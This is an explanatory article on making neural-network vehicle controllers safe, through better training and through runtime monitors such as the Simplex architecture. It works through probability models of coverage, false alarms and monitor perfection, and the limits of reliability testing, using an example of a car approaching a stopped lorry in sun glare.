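# Safe learned controllers: reducing error rates and detecting unsafe states at runtime

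## What learned controllers and runtime monitors are

A learned controller is a control program whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error rather than from hand-written rules. Most are neural networks, programs with many adjustable numbers that training tunes until the outputs are good enough. Engineers use learned controllers to steer cars and to find the runway for a landing aircraft, largely because nobody can write rules for every image a camera might record. These controllers fail in ways that are hard to predict, and a failure while controlling a vehicle can kill people.

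Engineers can make such a vehicle safer in two ways. They can improve the controller so that it makes fewer errors, through better training and through testing and formal proof before release. Or they can add a runtime monitor, which tracks the system during operation and raises an alarm when its checks indicate that a hazard is present or near. The alarm triggers a fallback, such as braking, switching to a simpler controller, or handing control to a person. Engineers disagree about whether either approach can replace the other.

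### A stopped lorry in sun glare

Suppose a car with a learned controller is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) towards a lorry stopped in its lane 100 metres ahead, and the sun is low. One part of the controller's network turns the camera image into a list of nearby objects, another part uses the list to plan a path for the next few seconds, and ordinary software turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Glare, which also comes up in investigations of real crashes, has whitened the part of the image where the lorry is. The list therefore omits the lorry, and the planned path continues straight ahead without slowing down.

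The car has not hit anything yet, but it is in a hazard, which is a state from which an accident follows unless something other than the controller intervenes. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) made a similar distinction in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, dividing a machine's states into operational states, mishap states that bring damage or injury, and hazardous states, which are neither. They defined the safety margin as the shortest distance between the operational states and the mishap states, and gave the distance to the edge of a cliff as an example.

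The controller error rate is the number of hazards the controller, acting alone, creates per kilometre or per hour. The accident rate is how often the whole vehicle, with controller and monitor working together, has an accident. Coverage is the share of the controller's hazards that the monitor and fallback together keep from becoming accidents. The accident rate can therefore fall because the controller errs less or because coverage rises.

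If the car is given a radar, a monitor can compare the radar's readings with the planned path. At 100 metres the radar registers a stationary object on that path and the monitor raises an alarm. If the brakes slow the car by 6 metres per second every second, stopping from 25 metres per second takes 25²/(2 × 6), or about 52 metres. The car must therefore start braking within 48 metres, or 1.9 seconds, of the alarm. This 1.9 seconds is the warning time, the time between an alarm and the moment when the accident becomes unavoidable. Automatic brakes that respond within 0.3 seconds stop the car about 40 metres short of the lorry.

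If the radar registers the lorry only at 40 metres, the car, with the same brakes, hits it at about 15 metres per second. If the alarm comes at 100 metres but the fallback is a driver who needs three seconds to look up and brake, the car hits the lorry at 18 metres per second, even though the alarm was correct and early.

### Making the controller err less often

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, start from a measure of how often a network is wrong:

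$$G = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\{N(x) \neq f(x)\} \cdot O(x)$$

x runs over all possible inputs, N(x) is the network's answer, f(x) is the right answer, and O(x) is the probability that x occurs in operation. The term in braces is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Each error is weighted by the probability of its input, so a network can score very well on G and still fail on every image of a lorry in glare, if such images are rare enough. G also differs from the controller error rate, because many wrong answers, such as a misread shop sign, create no hazard.

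Bensalem and colleagues split G into three parts and tie each to a stage of development. Estimation error is the gap between the trained network and the best network of the same design. Better training narrows it, which for the lorry would mean many more examples of stopped vehicles against a low sun. Approximation error is the gap between the best network of that design and the best possible classifier, and closing it requires redesigning the network. Bayes error is the error that even the best possible classifier would make, because the input does not determine the answer. Training cannot remove it, though better data collection can reduce it. If glare makes a lorry and an empty road produce the same white patch, more training on such images will not enable the network to tell them apart, and the remedy is a different sensor. One candidate is lidar, which measures distance with its own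 laser light.

A controller can be trained in simulation, where its mistakes do no physical damage. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, trained a small network by trial and error to drive a rover along simulated corridors. The reward was the distance gained minus a fixed penalty of 1 for each step, 300 for reaching the end, and −100 for a collision. The network then drove a real rover down the laboratory's corridors without further tuning. But when the researchers doubled its speed commands, to a maximum of 2 metres per second, the rover began to weave towards the walls, probably because the network had not been trained at that speed.

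### What a monitor can watch

A monitor can take its evidence from the controller's inputs, internal signals, or planned action, or from the state of the vehicle.

The simplest check on a system's inputs is whether it is within its operational domain, the conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which it is approved to operate. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) quotes the car industry's definition, which also includes the time of day and the presence or absence of particular traffic. A monitor can compare these conditions with a list. It can also compare the camera image with the training images and flag it if it looks statistically unusual. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate checks. The distinction matters in the lorry example because a motorway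 on a clear afternoon may be well inside the operational domain, and so pass the first check, while the glare may still be very different from anything in the training data.

Dario and colleagues point out, however, that a network can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one. They therefore define another category of monitor, which looks for signs in the network's internal states or outputs that this particular network is about to fail. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) argues for monitoring the internal states. Guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, lists three targets for monitoring: the input, the output, and the network's internal representation of the situation. An image can look normal and the output can look confident while the features the network's final stage relies on are missing from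 that representation.

The planned action and the vehicle's state are much smaller signals. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, built monitors for a driving network called VAD. One used 512 numbers from inside the network, and another used 24 numbers readable from outside it: the driving command, the car's own motion, and six points on the planned path. The monitor using the 24 numbers predicted large path errors better, and adding the 512 internal numbers to it brought no statistically clear gain.

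The choice of signal also affects how far the monitor shares the controller's weaknesses. In a common-cause failure, one fault or condition makes both the controller and the monitor fail. If the lorry monitor used the car's camera instead of a radar, the glare could blind both. Nesti and colleagues used only lidar in their rover's monitor for a similar reason, citing lighting among the problems with camera images. But their network steered using the same lidar distances, so a lidar fault could still have made both fail.

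### The Simplex architecture

The best-known way to join a monitor to an untrusted controller is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. They designed it to let factories and armed forces replace control software while the machinery was running, not to make learned controllers safe. The usual protection, having several computers vote on each output, worked badly for upgrades because a new program had no effect unless a majority of the computers ran it, and then a fault in it brought the system down. In their demonstration, a computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over without constant correction, and audience members could insert bugs into the control software. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the design to a machine for making semiconductors.

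Sha explains the principle with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot prove a fast one. They run the fast program and let it rearrange items but not add, delete or alter any. A small verified program then checks whether the result is in order. If the check fails, or a timer runs out first, the slow program sorts the items. Checking a vehicle's controller is harder, because often nobody can tell whether a given steering command is correct. Simplex therefore checks where the command would lead. It rejects a command that might lead to instability and accepts any other without confirming that it is correct.

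The design combines a high-performance controller, which can be a neural network, with a simpler trusted controller that engineers can analyse thoroughly. Decision logic chooses between them and normally uses the high-performance controller. Before the system runs, the designer identifies the states that break no safety limit. The recovery region is the subset of these states from which the trusted controller can always regain control without crossing a limit. In each control cycle, many times a second, the decision logic estimates the current state from the sensors. It sends the high-performance controller's command to the motors while the state is inside the recovery region, and switches to the trusted controller's command when the state reaches the region's boundary.

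The switch has to happen at the boundary of the recovery region because switching at the safety limit would be too late. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, gives the example of a car 3 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 3 metres per second, which is safe now but will not be safe one second later. In the lorry example, the boundary is 52 metres from the lorry at 25 metres per second, but only 13 metres away at half that speed. Designers also add a margin for the time between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which shrinks the region by the state's maximum rate of change multiplied by the length of one time step. With ten checks a second, this moves the lorry's boundary from 52 metres to between 54 and 55.

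For simple machines, mathematics supplies the region. Nesti and colleagues described their pendulum by a vector **x** of four numbers, two angles and their rates of change, and computed a matrix P such that every state with

$$\mathbf{x}^{T} P\, \mathbf{x} < 1$$

is one from which the trusted controller brings the rod back upright. The left-hand side serves as an index of instability. At 1 the decision logic switched to the trusted controller, and it returned control to the neural network only once the index had fallen below 0.1, which kept the two from alternating rapidly. When the experimenters gave the pendulum a hard push, the network drove it towards instability, the trusted controller recovered it, and the network resumed. Strictly, the logic should test the predicted next state, because a single bad command could carry the system past the boundary between checks. Nesti and colleagues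 left that step out for lack of computing time, and argued that their estimate of the region was cautious enough to make up for it.

Cars in traffic need a different calculation. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) computes the set of states the vehicle could reach, and switches to the safety controller if that set overlaps an obstacle or the states another vehicle could reach. Later designs also change other parts. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the trusted controller in the classic version stays in charge permanently after a switch. The paper adds a way to return control to the learned controller. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) drops the requirement to verify the backup controller in advance and relies on checks during operation. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical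 Systems* (2019) blends the two controllers' commands to soften the abrupt change at the switch.

Runtime assurance is the general name for designs in which a trusted monitor and fallback keep an untrusted controller inside safe limits. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that the untrusted controller may be a neural network, complex software or a human pilot. Sha's example of a system in use is the Boeing 777, whose complex flight control software should keep the aircraft within limits that a simpler controller, derived from the older 747, can handle.

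All of this assumes that the decision logic receives the correct state. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, argue that the weak point in self-driving cars is perception, the interpretation of sensor data, and that Simplex does not protect against perception errors. If the state estimate omits a lorry, the decision logic will not trigger braking for it, even if the braking boundary was calculated perfectly.

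### Detecting a hazard and averting it

A monitor can identify a problem but, as *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* observes, it cannot decide how to respond. The fallback handles the response, and it can fail even when the monitor works. Hard braking may cause a collision with a vehicle close behind, and a swerve may end in an occupied lane. Jackson and colleagues note that the automatic emergency brakes already common in cars can act too late to prevent a crash. Coverage therefore counts only hazards for which the alarm came early enough and triggered a fallback that worked.

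A monitor can give more warning time by raising alarms sooner and on weaker evidence, but it will then raise more false alarms, meaning alarms when the controller needed no help. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reports that several of the monitors it tested raised so many false alarms that the driving functions would often disengage and hand control back to the driver. Nesti and colleagues met the same problem in their corridor, which was about two metres wide. They made the rover's safety zones smaller at the sides than cautious design would suggest, because larger ones would have kept stopping it for no reason.

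Jackson and colleagues doubt that a conventional car monitor can be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and still prevent collisions across a wide range of normal conditions. In snow, for example, a simple lidar monitor that brakes when a few laser reflections come from nearby will stop for snowflakes, but one that brakes only when most do will miss a motorcycle. Software that tells snowflakes from motorcycles would solve the problem but may be too complex to verify. Jackson and colleagues instead propose that the main controller select the sensor readings that show the road is clear, so that the monitor only has to check them.

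### Substitutes or complements

One position holds that a good enough controller makes the monitor unnecessary. The controller's error rate must be low enough to accept without further protection, and there must be some way to show that it is. The controller need not be perfect, and Bensalem and colleagues think a perfect one is unlikely ever to exist for a real-world task. Part of the position's appeal is economic. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on a 2001 article by Sha, lists among Sha's premises that all budgets are finite and that a second, different component takes effort away from the main one. On this view, the money for a monitor would be better spent on training data.

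The opposite position is that a good enough monitor makes controller errors tolerable. Sha writes that engineers can "safely exploit" complex components with unsafe behaviours, as long as simple software guarantees the critical properties. Nesti and colleagues go further and treat learned components as untrustworthy by definition, so their safety argument rests on the monitor, the fallback and the barriers that isolate both from the network. The controller's quality then affects how well and how smoothly the vehicle drives, while the accident rate depends on whether the monitor's coverage stays high in the conditions where the controller fails.

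Others hold that the two approaches need each other. A controller will meet conditions that its training left out, and a monitor paired with a poor controller would keep the vehicle in fallback for much of its journey. The tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) presents monitoring as one technique to combine with testing and formal verification. The two approaches can also support each other. Bensalem and colleagues describe a development cycle in which engineers use the failures they find for further training. Phan and colleagues built retraining into the vehicle itself. After the trusted controller takes over, their system retrains the neural network to make another takeover less likely.

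## Probability models of a controller paired with a monitor

The definitions of controller error rate, coverage and accident rate already give a simple model. If a controller creates h hazards per million kilometres, and the monitor and fallback together avert a share c of them, the accident rate is

$$A = h(1 - c)$$

With a hazard rate h of 10 per million km and monitor coverage c of 90%, the vehicle has 1 accident per million km and the monitor prevents 9. If better training halves the hazards to 5, the vehicle has 0.5 accidents and the monitor prevents 4.5. The number of accidents the monitor prevents is hc, so it is proportional to h. Similarly, halving the hazards prevents 5 accidents per million km in a vehicle with no monitor, but only 0.5 in a vehicle with this one. Better training and monitoring are substitutes in the sense that each reduces the number of accidents the other prevents.

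A monitor with 90% coverage prevents nine accidents in ten whether the controller creates 10 hazards per million km or 0.01, and halving the hazard rate h halves the accident rate whatever the monitor's coverage. A manufacturer could therefore reach a target of 0.1 accidents per million km with 10 hazards per million km and 99% coverage, with 1 hazard and 90% coverage, or with 0.1 hazards and no monitor.

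Which combination of improvements takes the least effort depends on how quickly each kind gets harder. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity* why removing faults from a single program has diminishing returns. Engineers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining faults take longer to find and removing them improves reliability less. In a large set of problem reports on IBM systems, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years.

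At that stage, adding a second component can be a better use of money. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which one program ran with a second in reserve. The pair avoided about 70% of the failures the first would have had alone, which is 70% coverage in the terms used here. Experiments generally favour redundant designs "on average", according to *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000). These experiments do not show whether spending the same money on a single program would have achieved as much.

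### What "complementary" can mean

"Complementary" can also refer to things that A = h(1 − c) leaves out. A monitor might catch the particular failures that remain after training, or help show that a vehicle is safe when tests of the controller alone could not.

Assessors need extra evidence because strong reliability claims require so much testing. A demand is a situation in which a system must act. To be 99% confident that a system fails on at most one demand in 1,000, assessors must observe about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure, according to Littlewood and colleagues. A claim of one in 10,000 requires about 46,000, and one in a million requires about 4.6 million. Suppose assessors could instead show separately that a controller fails on at most one demand in 1,000 and that its monitor misses at most one failure in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates would support a claim of one in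 a million after about 9,200 tests. This multiplication is valid only if the monitor catches the controller's real failures as reliably as it caught the failures in its own tests.

Researchers first worked on this problem for pairs of programs that do the same job, where the system fails only if both do. If the programs fail on a random demand with probabilities P₁ and P₂, the probability that both fail is

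$$P_{12} = P_1 P_2 + \operatorname{cov}(\Omega_1, \Omega_2)$$

Ω₁ is 1 on demands where the first program fails and 0 elsewhere, and Ω₂ does the same for the second. The covariance is positive when both programs tend to fail on the same demands, and zero when their failures are unrelated. It is negative when each program tends to succeed where the other fails, which is what it means for two components to cover different failures.

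The covariance can be much larger than the product. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example with five possible demands and four programs that a development team might write. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of demands. If failures were independent, two such programs would fail together on 0.0034% of demands. The true figure is 0.37%, about 110 times higher, because most of the programs fail on the same two demands.

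John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written programs through a million test cases and found that they failed together clearly more often than independence would predict. Even so, groups of three programs that voted on the answer were about ten times as reliable, on average, as single programs. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application.

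The same reasoning applies to methods of finding faults before release. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues show that the value of combining techniques depends on how good each one is and on how far their successes depend on each other. If two excellent techniques find the same faults, using both is little better than using one.

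### Coverage depends on the controller

*Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) extended this analysis to systems in which one program does the work and another only checks it. Popov and Strigini observed that engineers argue a great deal about the value of writing a program twice, but commonly accept checkers as good practice without the same scrutiny.

A checker's coverage, they show, has no value until someone specifies the program that it checks. In a vehicle, the monitor receives a situation together with whatever the controller does in that situation. A different controller does different things on the same roads, so it presents the monitor with a different set of hazards. To describe this, let θ(x) be the probability that a controller from a given development process fails in situation x, and let C(x) be the probability that the monitor averts the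 accident if it does. Averaging over all situations, weighted by how often each occurs, gives

$$A = h(1 - \bar{C}) - \operatorname{cov}(\theta, C)$$

Here h is the average of θ and C̄ is the average of C. If the monitor works best in the situations where the controller fails most, the covariance is positive and accidents are rarer than h(1 − C̄). If the monitor is weakest there, the covariance is negative and accidents are more common than h(1 − C̄). Nobody knows the sign in advance, so without the covariance term, h(1 − C̄) is not a reliable upper or lower bound on the accident probability.

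C̄ is an average over driving situations, whereas the coverage c in the simple equation is an average over the hazards that this controller creates. An engineer obtains C̄ by testing a monitor in each kind of condition and weighting the results by the distance driven in each.

Suppose a car drives 90% of its distance in clear light and 10% towards a low sun. In every million km of this driving, its controller creates 8 hazards in clear light, of which the monitor averts 95%, and 2 in low sun, of which it averts 30%. The accident rate is therefore 8 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.7 = 1.8 per million km, and coverage, the share of all hazards averted, is 82%. Weighting the monitor's coverage by distance instead would give 88.5% and predict only 1.15 accidents per million km. The difference of 0.65 is the covariance term, which arises because the controller creates hazards at a higher rate in low sun, where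 the monitor averts a smaller share of them.

Now suppose the developers retrain the controller and leave the monitor alone. The table gives three possible results, per million km.

| Controller | Hazards in clear light | Hazards in low sun | Accidents | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 2 | 1.80 | 82% |
| Clear-light errors mostly fixed | 1 | 2 | 1.45 | 52% |
| The same, with one new low-sun hazard | 1 | 3 | 2.15 | 46% |
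| Low-sun errors fixed | 8 | 0 | 0.40 | 95% |

Fixing most of the clear-light errors cuts hazards by 70%, from 10 to 3. Accidents fall only to 1.45, rather than the 0.54 they would have reached if coverage had stayed at 82%, because the training removed hazards that the monitor was already handling and left the ones it mostly misses. If the same training also adds one low-sun hazard, the controller still creates 60% fewer hazards than the original, but the car has more accidents than it did with the original controller.

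Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, warn against measuring a monitor's coverage once, by extensive simulation, and then multiplying the uncovered share by the hazard rate of each new version of the controller. This shortcut, which fails in this example, would be convenient for manufacturers who retrain often, since they would never have to measure the accident rate of the whole vehicle. Terrosi and colleagues call it "illusory". In their simulation of a car, coverage fell and accidents rose after training.

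The last row of the table shows a better way to combine the two routes. Each low-sun hazard leads to 0.7 accidents on average and each clear-light hazard to 0.05, so removing one low-sun hazard prevents as many accidents as removing fourteen clear-light hazards. Developers who know where their monitor is weak can direct training there, and the two routes then do cover different failures. Developers who judge a new controller only by its own hazard count could easily choose the second row, with 3 hazards, over the fourth, with 8.

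According to Popov and Strigini, changing a component is certain to help only if the new version succeeds on some demands where the old one failed and fails on none where the old one succeeded. Otherwise a repair can do harm, for instance by removing a bug whose effects the checker caught and introducing one that it misses. Retraining rarely guarantees that the condition is met. It can alter many of a network's parameters at once, and Terrosi and colleagues point out that it leaves no record of the changes that could directly support verification. A manufacturer could rerun old test cases, but passing them would rule out new failures only on those cases.

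Coverage can also change when the vehicle operates in a different place or season, because the mix of situations is different. Popov and Strigini note that, in principle, a change in conditions or in the controller's faults could move coverage to any value between 0 and 1. They consider such extremes unlikely, but ask anyone who applies a measured value to new conditions to argue why the error should be small.

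They are also sceptical of a common way of measuring coverage, which is to insert faults deliberately and count how many the checker catches. This method can work for computer errors caused by cosmic rays, since a stronger beam of the same radiation produces the same kinds of error more often. But inserted design faults may have little in common with those already in the product, and the method may even rank several products wrongly. A learned controller's errors come from its design and training, so a monitor's score on inserted errors is open to the same objection.

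### When false alarms outweigh the benefit

Popov and Strigini left false alarms out of their model. On the road, a false alarm can cause an accident, and Terrosi and colleagues describe rear-end collisions after hard braking as frequent in road tests of some automated vehicles. If false alarms occur f times per million km and each causes an accident with probability k, the accident rate becomes

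$$A = h(1 - c) + fk$$

The monitor prevents hc accidents and causes fk, so it helps only while hc exceeds fk. Suppose it raises 1,000 false alarms per million km and one in a thousand causes an accident, so that fk = 1. With the original controller in the table, the monitor prevents 8.2 accidents and causes 1. Once most of the clear-light errors are gone, it prevents 1.55 and still causes 1. If further training brings the controller down to 1 hazard per million km, even a monitor with 90% coverage prevents only 0.9 accidents, and the car would be safer without it.

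The constant proportion in the simple model therefore holds only if the monitor does no harm. With false alarms, a given monitor can cause more accidents than it prevents if the controller is good enough. To reduce this risk, designers can require more evidence before an alarm, which lowers f but usually lowers c as well, or choose gentler braking, which lowers k but may avert fewer accidents. They should also weight accidents by severity, since being hit from behind at low speed is usually less serious than hitting a stationary lorry at 25 metres per second.

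The false-alarm rate also depends on the controller. Terrosi and colleagues give the example of a controller that learns bold manoeuvres it would complete safely. A monitor that classifies them as dangerous may trigger emergency braking, which may be riskier than the manoeuvre. Such a controller might create fewer hazards than its predecessor and still cause more alarms.

An alarm is also weaker evidence of danger when hazards are rarer. For example, a monitor might detect 90% of hazards and raise a false alarm on 0.1% of checks without a hazard. If a million checks include 100 hazards, the monitor raises 90 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so about 8% of its alarms are true. Suppose a better controller reduces the hazards to 1 per million checks, while the monitor's detection and false alarm rates stay the same. The monitor then raises an average of 0.9 true alarms and still about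 1,000 false ones, so only about 0.09% of its alarms are true.

To restore the 8% share, the designers would have to make false alarms a hundred times rarer without missing more hazards. At ten checks a second, even the original false-alarm rate means one false alarm every 100 seconds, which is far too often for a fallback that brakes hard. A monitor with 90% detection and 0.1% false alarms can therefore be useful with a poor controller but become unusable as the controller improves.

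### A bound for monitors that may be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to avoid estimating the covariance for a special kind of monitor. Assessors estimate the probability that the monitor is imperfect, rather than how often it fails. A monitor is perfect if it never misses a violation of the safety property it checks, however long it operates.

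The idea came from the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. One of its two shutdown systems ran about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code had no faults. The other was hard-wired and much simpler, so such a claim was conceivable. Regulators might accept that the simpler system was highly likely to be perfect, even if they did not accept this as certain.

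For a monitored system, Littlewood and Rushby write F_A for the controller's failure rate and P_B1 for the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting failures. Suppose at first that assessors know both numbers. An undetected failure during a short time δt requires the controller to fail and the monitor to miss it. Since only an imperfect monitor can miss a failure,

$$P(\text{controller fails, monitor misses}) \le P(\text{controller fails, monitor imperfect})$$

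The right-hand side equals F_A δt × P_B1. Multiplication is valid here because whether the monitor is perfect is a fixed property of its design, and learning that it has a flaw somewhere gives no information about whether the controller will fail in the next second. A monitor's miss rate could not be multiplied in the same way, because if a monitor misses 1% of hazards, they may be exactly the hazards that a particular controller creates. Dividing by δt bounds the rate of undetected failures at F_A × P_B1. The bound is pessimistic because it treats an imperfect monitor as one that misses every failure.

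In practice assessors have only estimates, and their doubts about the two components may be linked. If the controller fails in testing because of a bad sensor, and the monitor uses the same sensor, the failure should lower their confidence in both. Littlewood and Rushby therefore put failures that come from shared mechanisms into a separate term, M₁. They argue that assessors can plausibly treat what remains as independent, because a complex controller and a very simple monitor differ so much in purpose and design. The result is

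$$\text{undetected failure rate} \le M_1 + F_A \times P_{B1}$$

Suppose the controller fails 10 times per million km and the probability that the monitor is imperfect is one in 1,000. If the two share no failure mechanisms, the bound is 0.01 undetected failures per million km, a thousandfold improvement on the controller alone. If a shared camera causes both to fail 0.5 times per million km, the bound rises to 0.51. Because shared failures now dominate the bound, reducing the controller's failure rate tenfold lowers it only to 0.501, as does cutting the probability that the monitor is imperfect to one in 10,000. Giving the monitor a separate sensor that halves the shared failure rate lowers the bound to 0.26.

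Littlewood and Rushby are optimistic that good design can make M₁ small in monitored systems, but their figures for paired shutdown systems are less encouraging. They suggest allowing 10⁻⁵ for the probability of a failure common to both, in line with a limit that British nuclear guidance recommends. If the other two probabilities are each 10⁻⁴, their product is 10⁻⁸, a thousandth of the common term.

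If shared failures are under control, the approach can provide evidence that testing could not. For paired shutdown systems, a related result by Littlewood and Povyakalo lets assessors "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident that the complex system fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, and 90% confident that the simple one's probability of imperfection is below one in 10,000, they can be 85% confident that the pair fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. Reaching the same confidence by direct testing would take about 190 million demands without a failure. The calculation can replace that testing only if the 5% and 10% doubts include doubts about anything the two systems share.

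False alarms have a similar bound, but the controller's failure rate does not appear in it. The full expression for risk, with K₁ as the cost of an undetected failure and K₂ as the cost of a false alarm, is

$$\text{risk} \le K_1 (M_1 + F_A P_{B1}) + K_2 (M_2 + F_{B2} P_{B2})$$

M₂ is the rate of false alarms from shared mechanisms, P_B2 is the probability that the monitor is imperfect with respect to false alarms, and F_B2 is its false-alarm rate if it is. Improving the controller reduces only the first half of the expression. Littlewood and Rushby would accept a probability of imperfection of one in 1,000 for missed failures, but for false alarms they suggest one in a million unless the consequences are mild. Tests that show a low false-alarm rate could justify relaxing that figure.

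### Whether a learned monitor could qualify

Believing that a monitor is perfect requires strong evidence. Littlewood and Rushby describe a very simple program, a formal statement of the property it must check, and a proof that it does so. The program must also pass all its tests. A single failure during the final assessment invalidates the claim of perfection, and the developers must then replace the monitor entirely. Littlewood and Rushby consider a probability of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for software analyzed this way.

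A learned monitor, such as a network that flags unusual camera images, fits this description badly. If its developers report that it misses 10% of hazards, it is certainly imperfect, so P_B1 is 1 and the bound becomes M₁ + F_A, the same as for a vehicle with no monitor. Such a monitor may still prevent many accidents, but to find out how many, assessors have to return to its coverage and how that coverage depends on the controller.

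Even if a learned monitor had missed nothing so far, most of the evidence needed to show that it is perfect would still be missing. As Terrosi and colleagues observe, a network has no explicit design that engineers derived from a specification, so there is little to base a proof on. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that testing is not enough for critical systems and that engineers must know how a system works and how it fails. The Bayes error that Bensalem and colleagues describe is another obstacle, because a monitor cannot be perfect if glare may hide a lorry in the images it relies on.

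One response is to claim less. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", meaning a failure probability below some very small number ε. In their example, a nuclear protection system that expects about 100 demands in its lifetime needs an ε of about 10⁻⁴ to have a 99% chance of never failing. For two systems of which either can bring the plant to a safe state, the bound becomes

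$$P(\text{both fail}) \le \varepsilon(1 - p_B) + p_A p_B$$

p_A is the probability that the complex system fails on a demand, and p_B is the probability that the simple one is not quasi-perfect. The controller's reliability does not reduce the ε term, because the simple system's rare failures might all fall on demands where the complex one also fails. With ε = 10⁻⁴, p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the bound is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, nine times better than the complex system alone. True perfection with the same p_B would have given a hundredfold improvement.

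Testing could in principle support such a claim for a learned monitor, but it would take tens of thousands of demands without a miss, in conditions that match real operation. The developers would also have to restart the test each time they retrained the monitor. Littlewood and colleagues say the conservative course after a fix is to treat the program as new and count only the failure-free operation since then.

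Another response is to confine learning to perception and keep the monitor's decision rule simple enough to prove correct. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, treat learned components as untrusted black boxes that need external checks, but concede that the checker may itself need AI to perceive its surroundings. They ask that an AI-based checker differ from the system it monitors and be demonstrably more reliable. The proof of the decision rule covers only what happens after perception. If the controller and monitor share a perception network, its errors belong in M₁. Separate networks may still fail on the same difficult images, which would reintroduce the covariance.

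Littlewood and Rushby caution that even a flawless proof of a monitor covers only the measurable property that designers chose to stand in for the danger. In two aircraft incidents they discuss, that property was a poor indicator of the danger. They see little point in demanding a high probability of perfection from a monitor whose property tracks the danger badly. Assessors also cannot include this weakness in the probability of imperfection, because how well the property tracks the danger varies between situations.

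The simple lidar monitor that Jackson and colleagues criticise would brake for snowflakes even if engineers proved that it detects every nearby reflection. A monitored property can also be too narrow to cover every hazard. If 5% of a controller's 10 hazards per million km do not violate the property, even a perfect monitor will miss 0.5 hazards per million km, as many as the shared camera caused in the earlier example.

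## What testing and formal proof can show before deployment

Engineers need numbers to use the equation for the accident rate and the bound for possibly perfect monitors. Before release, they can get them by running the system and counting failures, or by proving that certain failures cannot happen. Counting works for moderate failure rates but becomes impractical at the lower rates required in aviation. Proofs don't have this limit, but they apply to a mathematical description of the vehicle and its surroundings, and nobody has a good description of what a learned perception system should do.

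### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and a failure in one hour makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda n}$. After n failure-free hours, engineers can reject, with 95% confidence, every rate at which so clean a run would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate that they cannot reject is the solution of

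$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A thousand failure-free hours of testing support a claim of at most three failures per thousand hours. One failure during the test raises that bound to about 4.7 per thousand hours.

The most frequently quoted requirement for critical systems on airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The table applies the rule to this requirement and to two weaker ones.

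| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 100 vehicles running nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 12.5 days |
| 1 per million hours | 3 million | 3.4 years |
| 1 per billion hours | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made the same point in 1993 for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would wait 114 years on average to see the first failure.

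Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One is to record how reliability improves as bugs are removed and extrapolate. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. The other is to test faster than real time, which works for a system that acts rarely. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time is 16 days. A flight controller that handles ten inputs a second gains nothing, and neither would a network that steers a car.

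Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by asking what a clean test record implies about the future. For an observer with no other information, the probability that a system survives another t hours after t₀ failure-free hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

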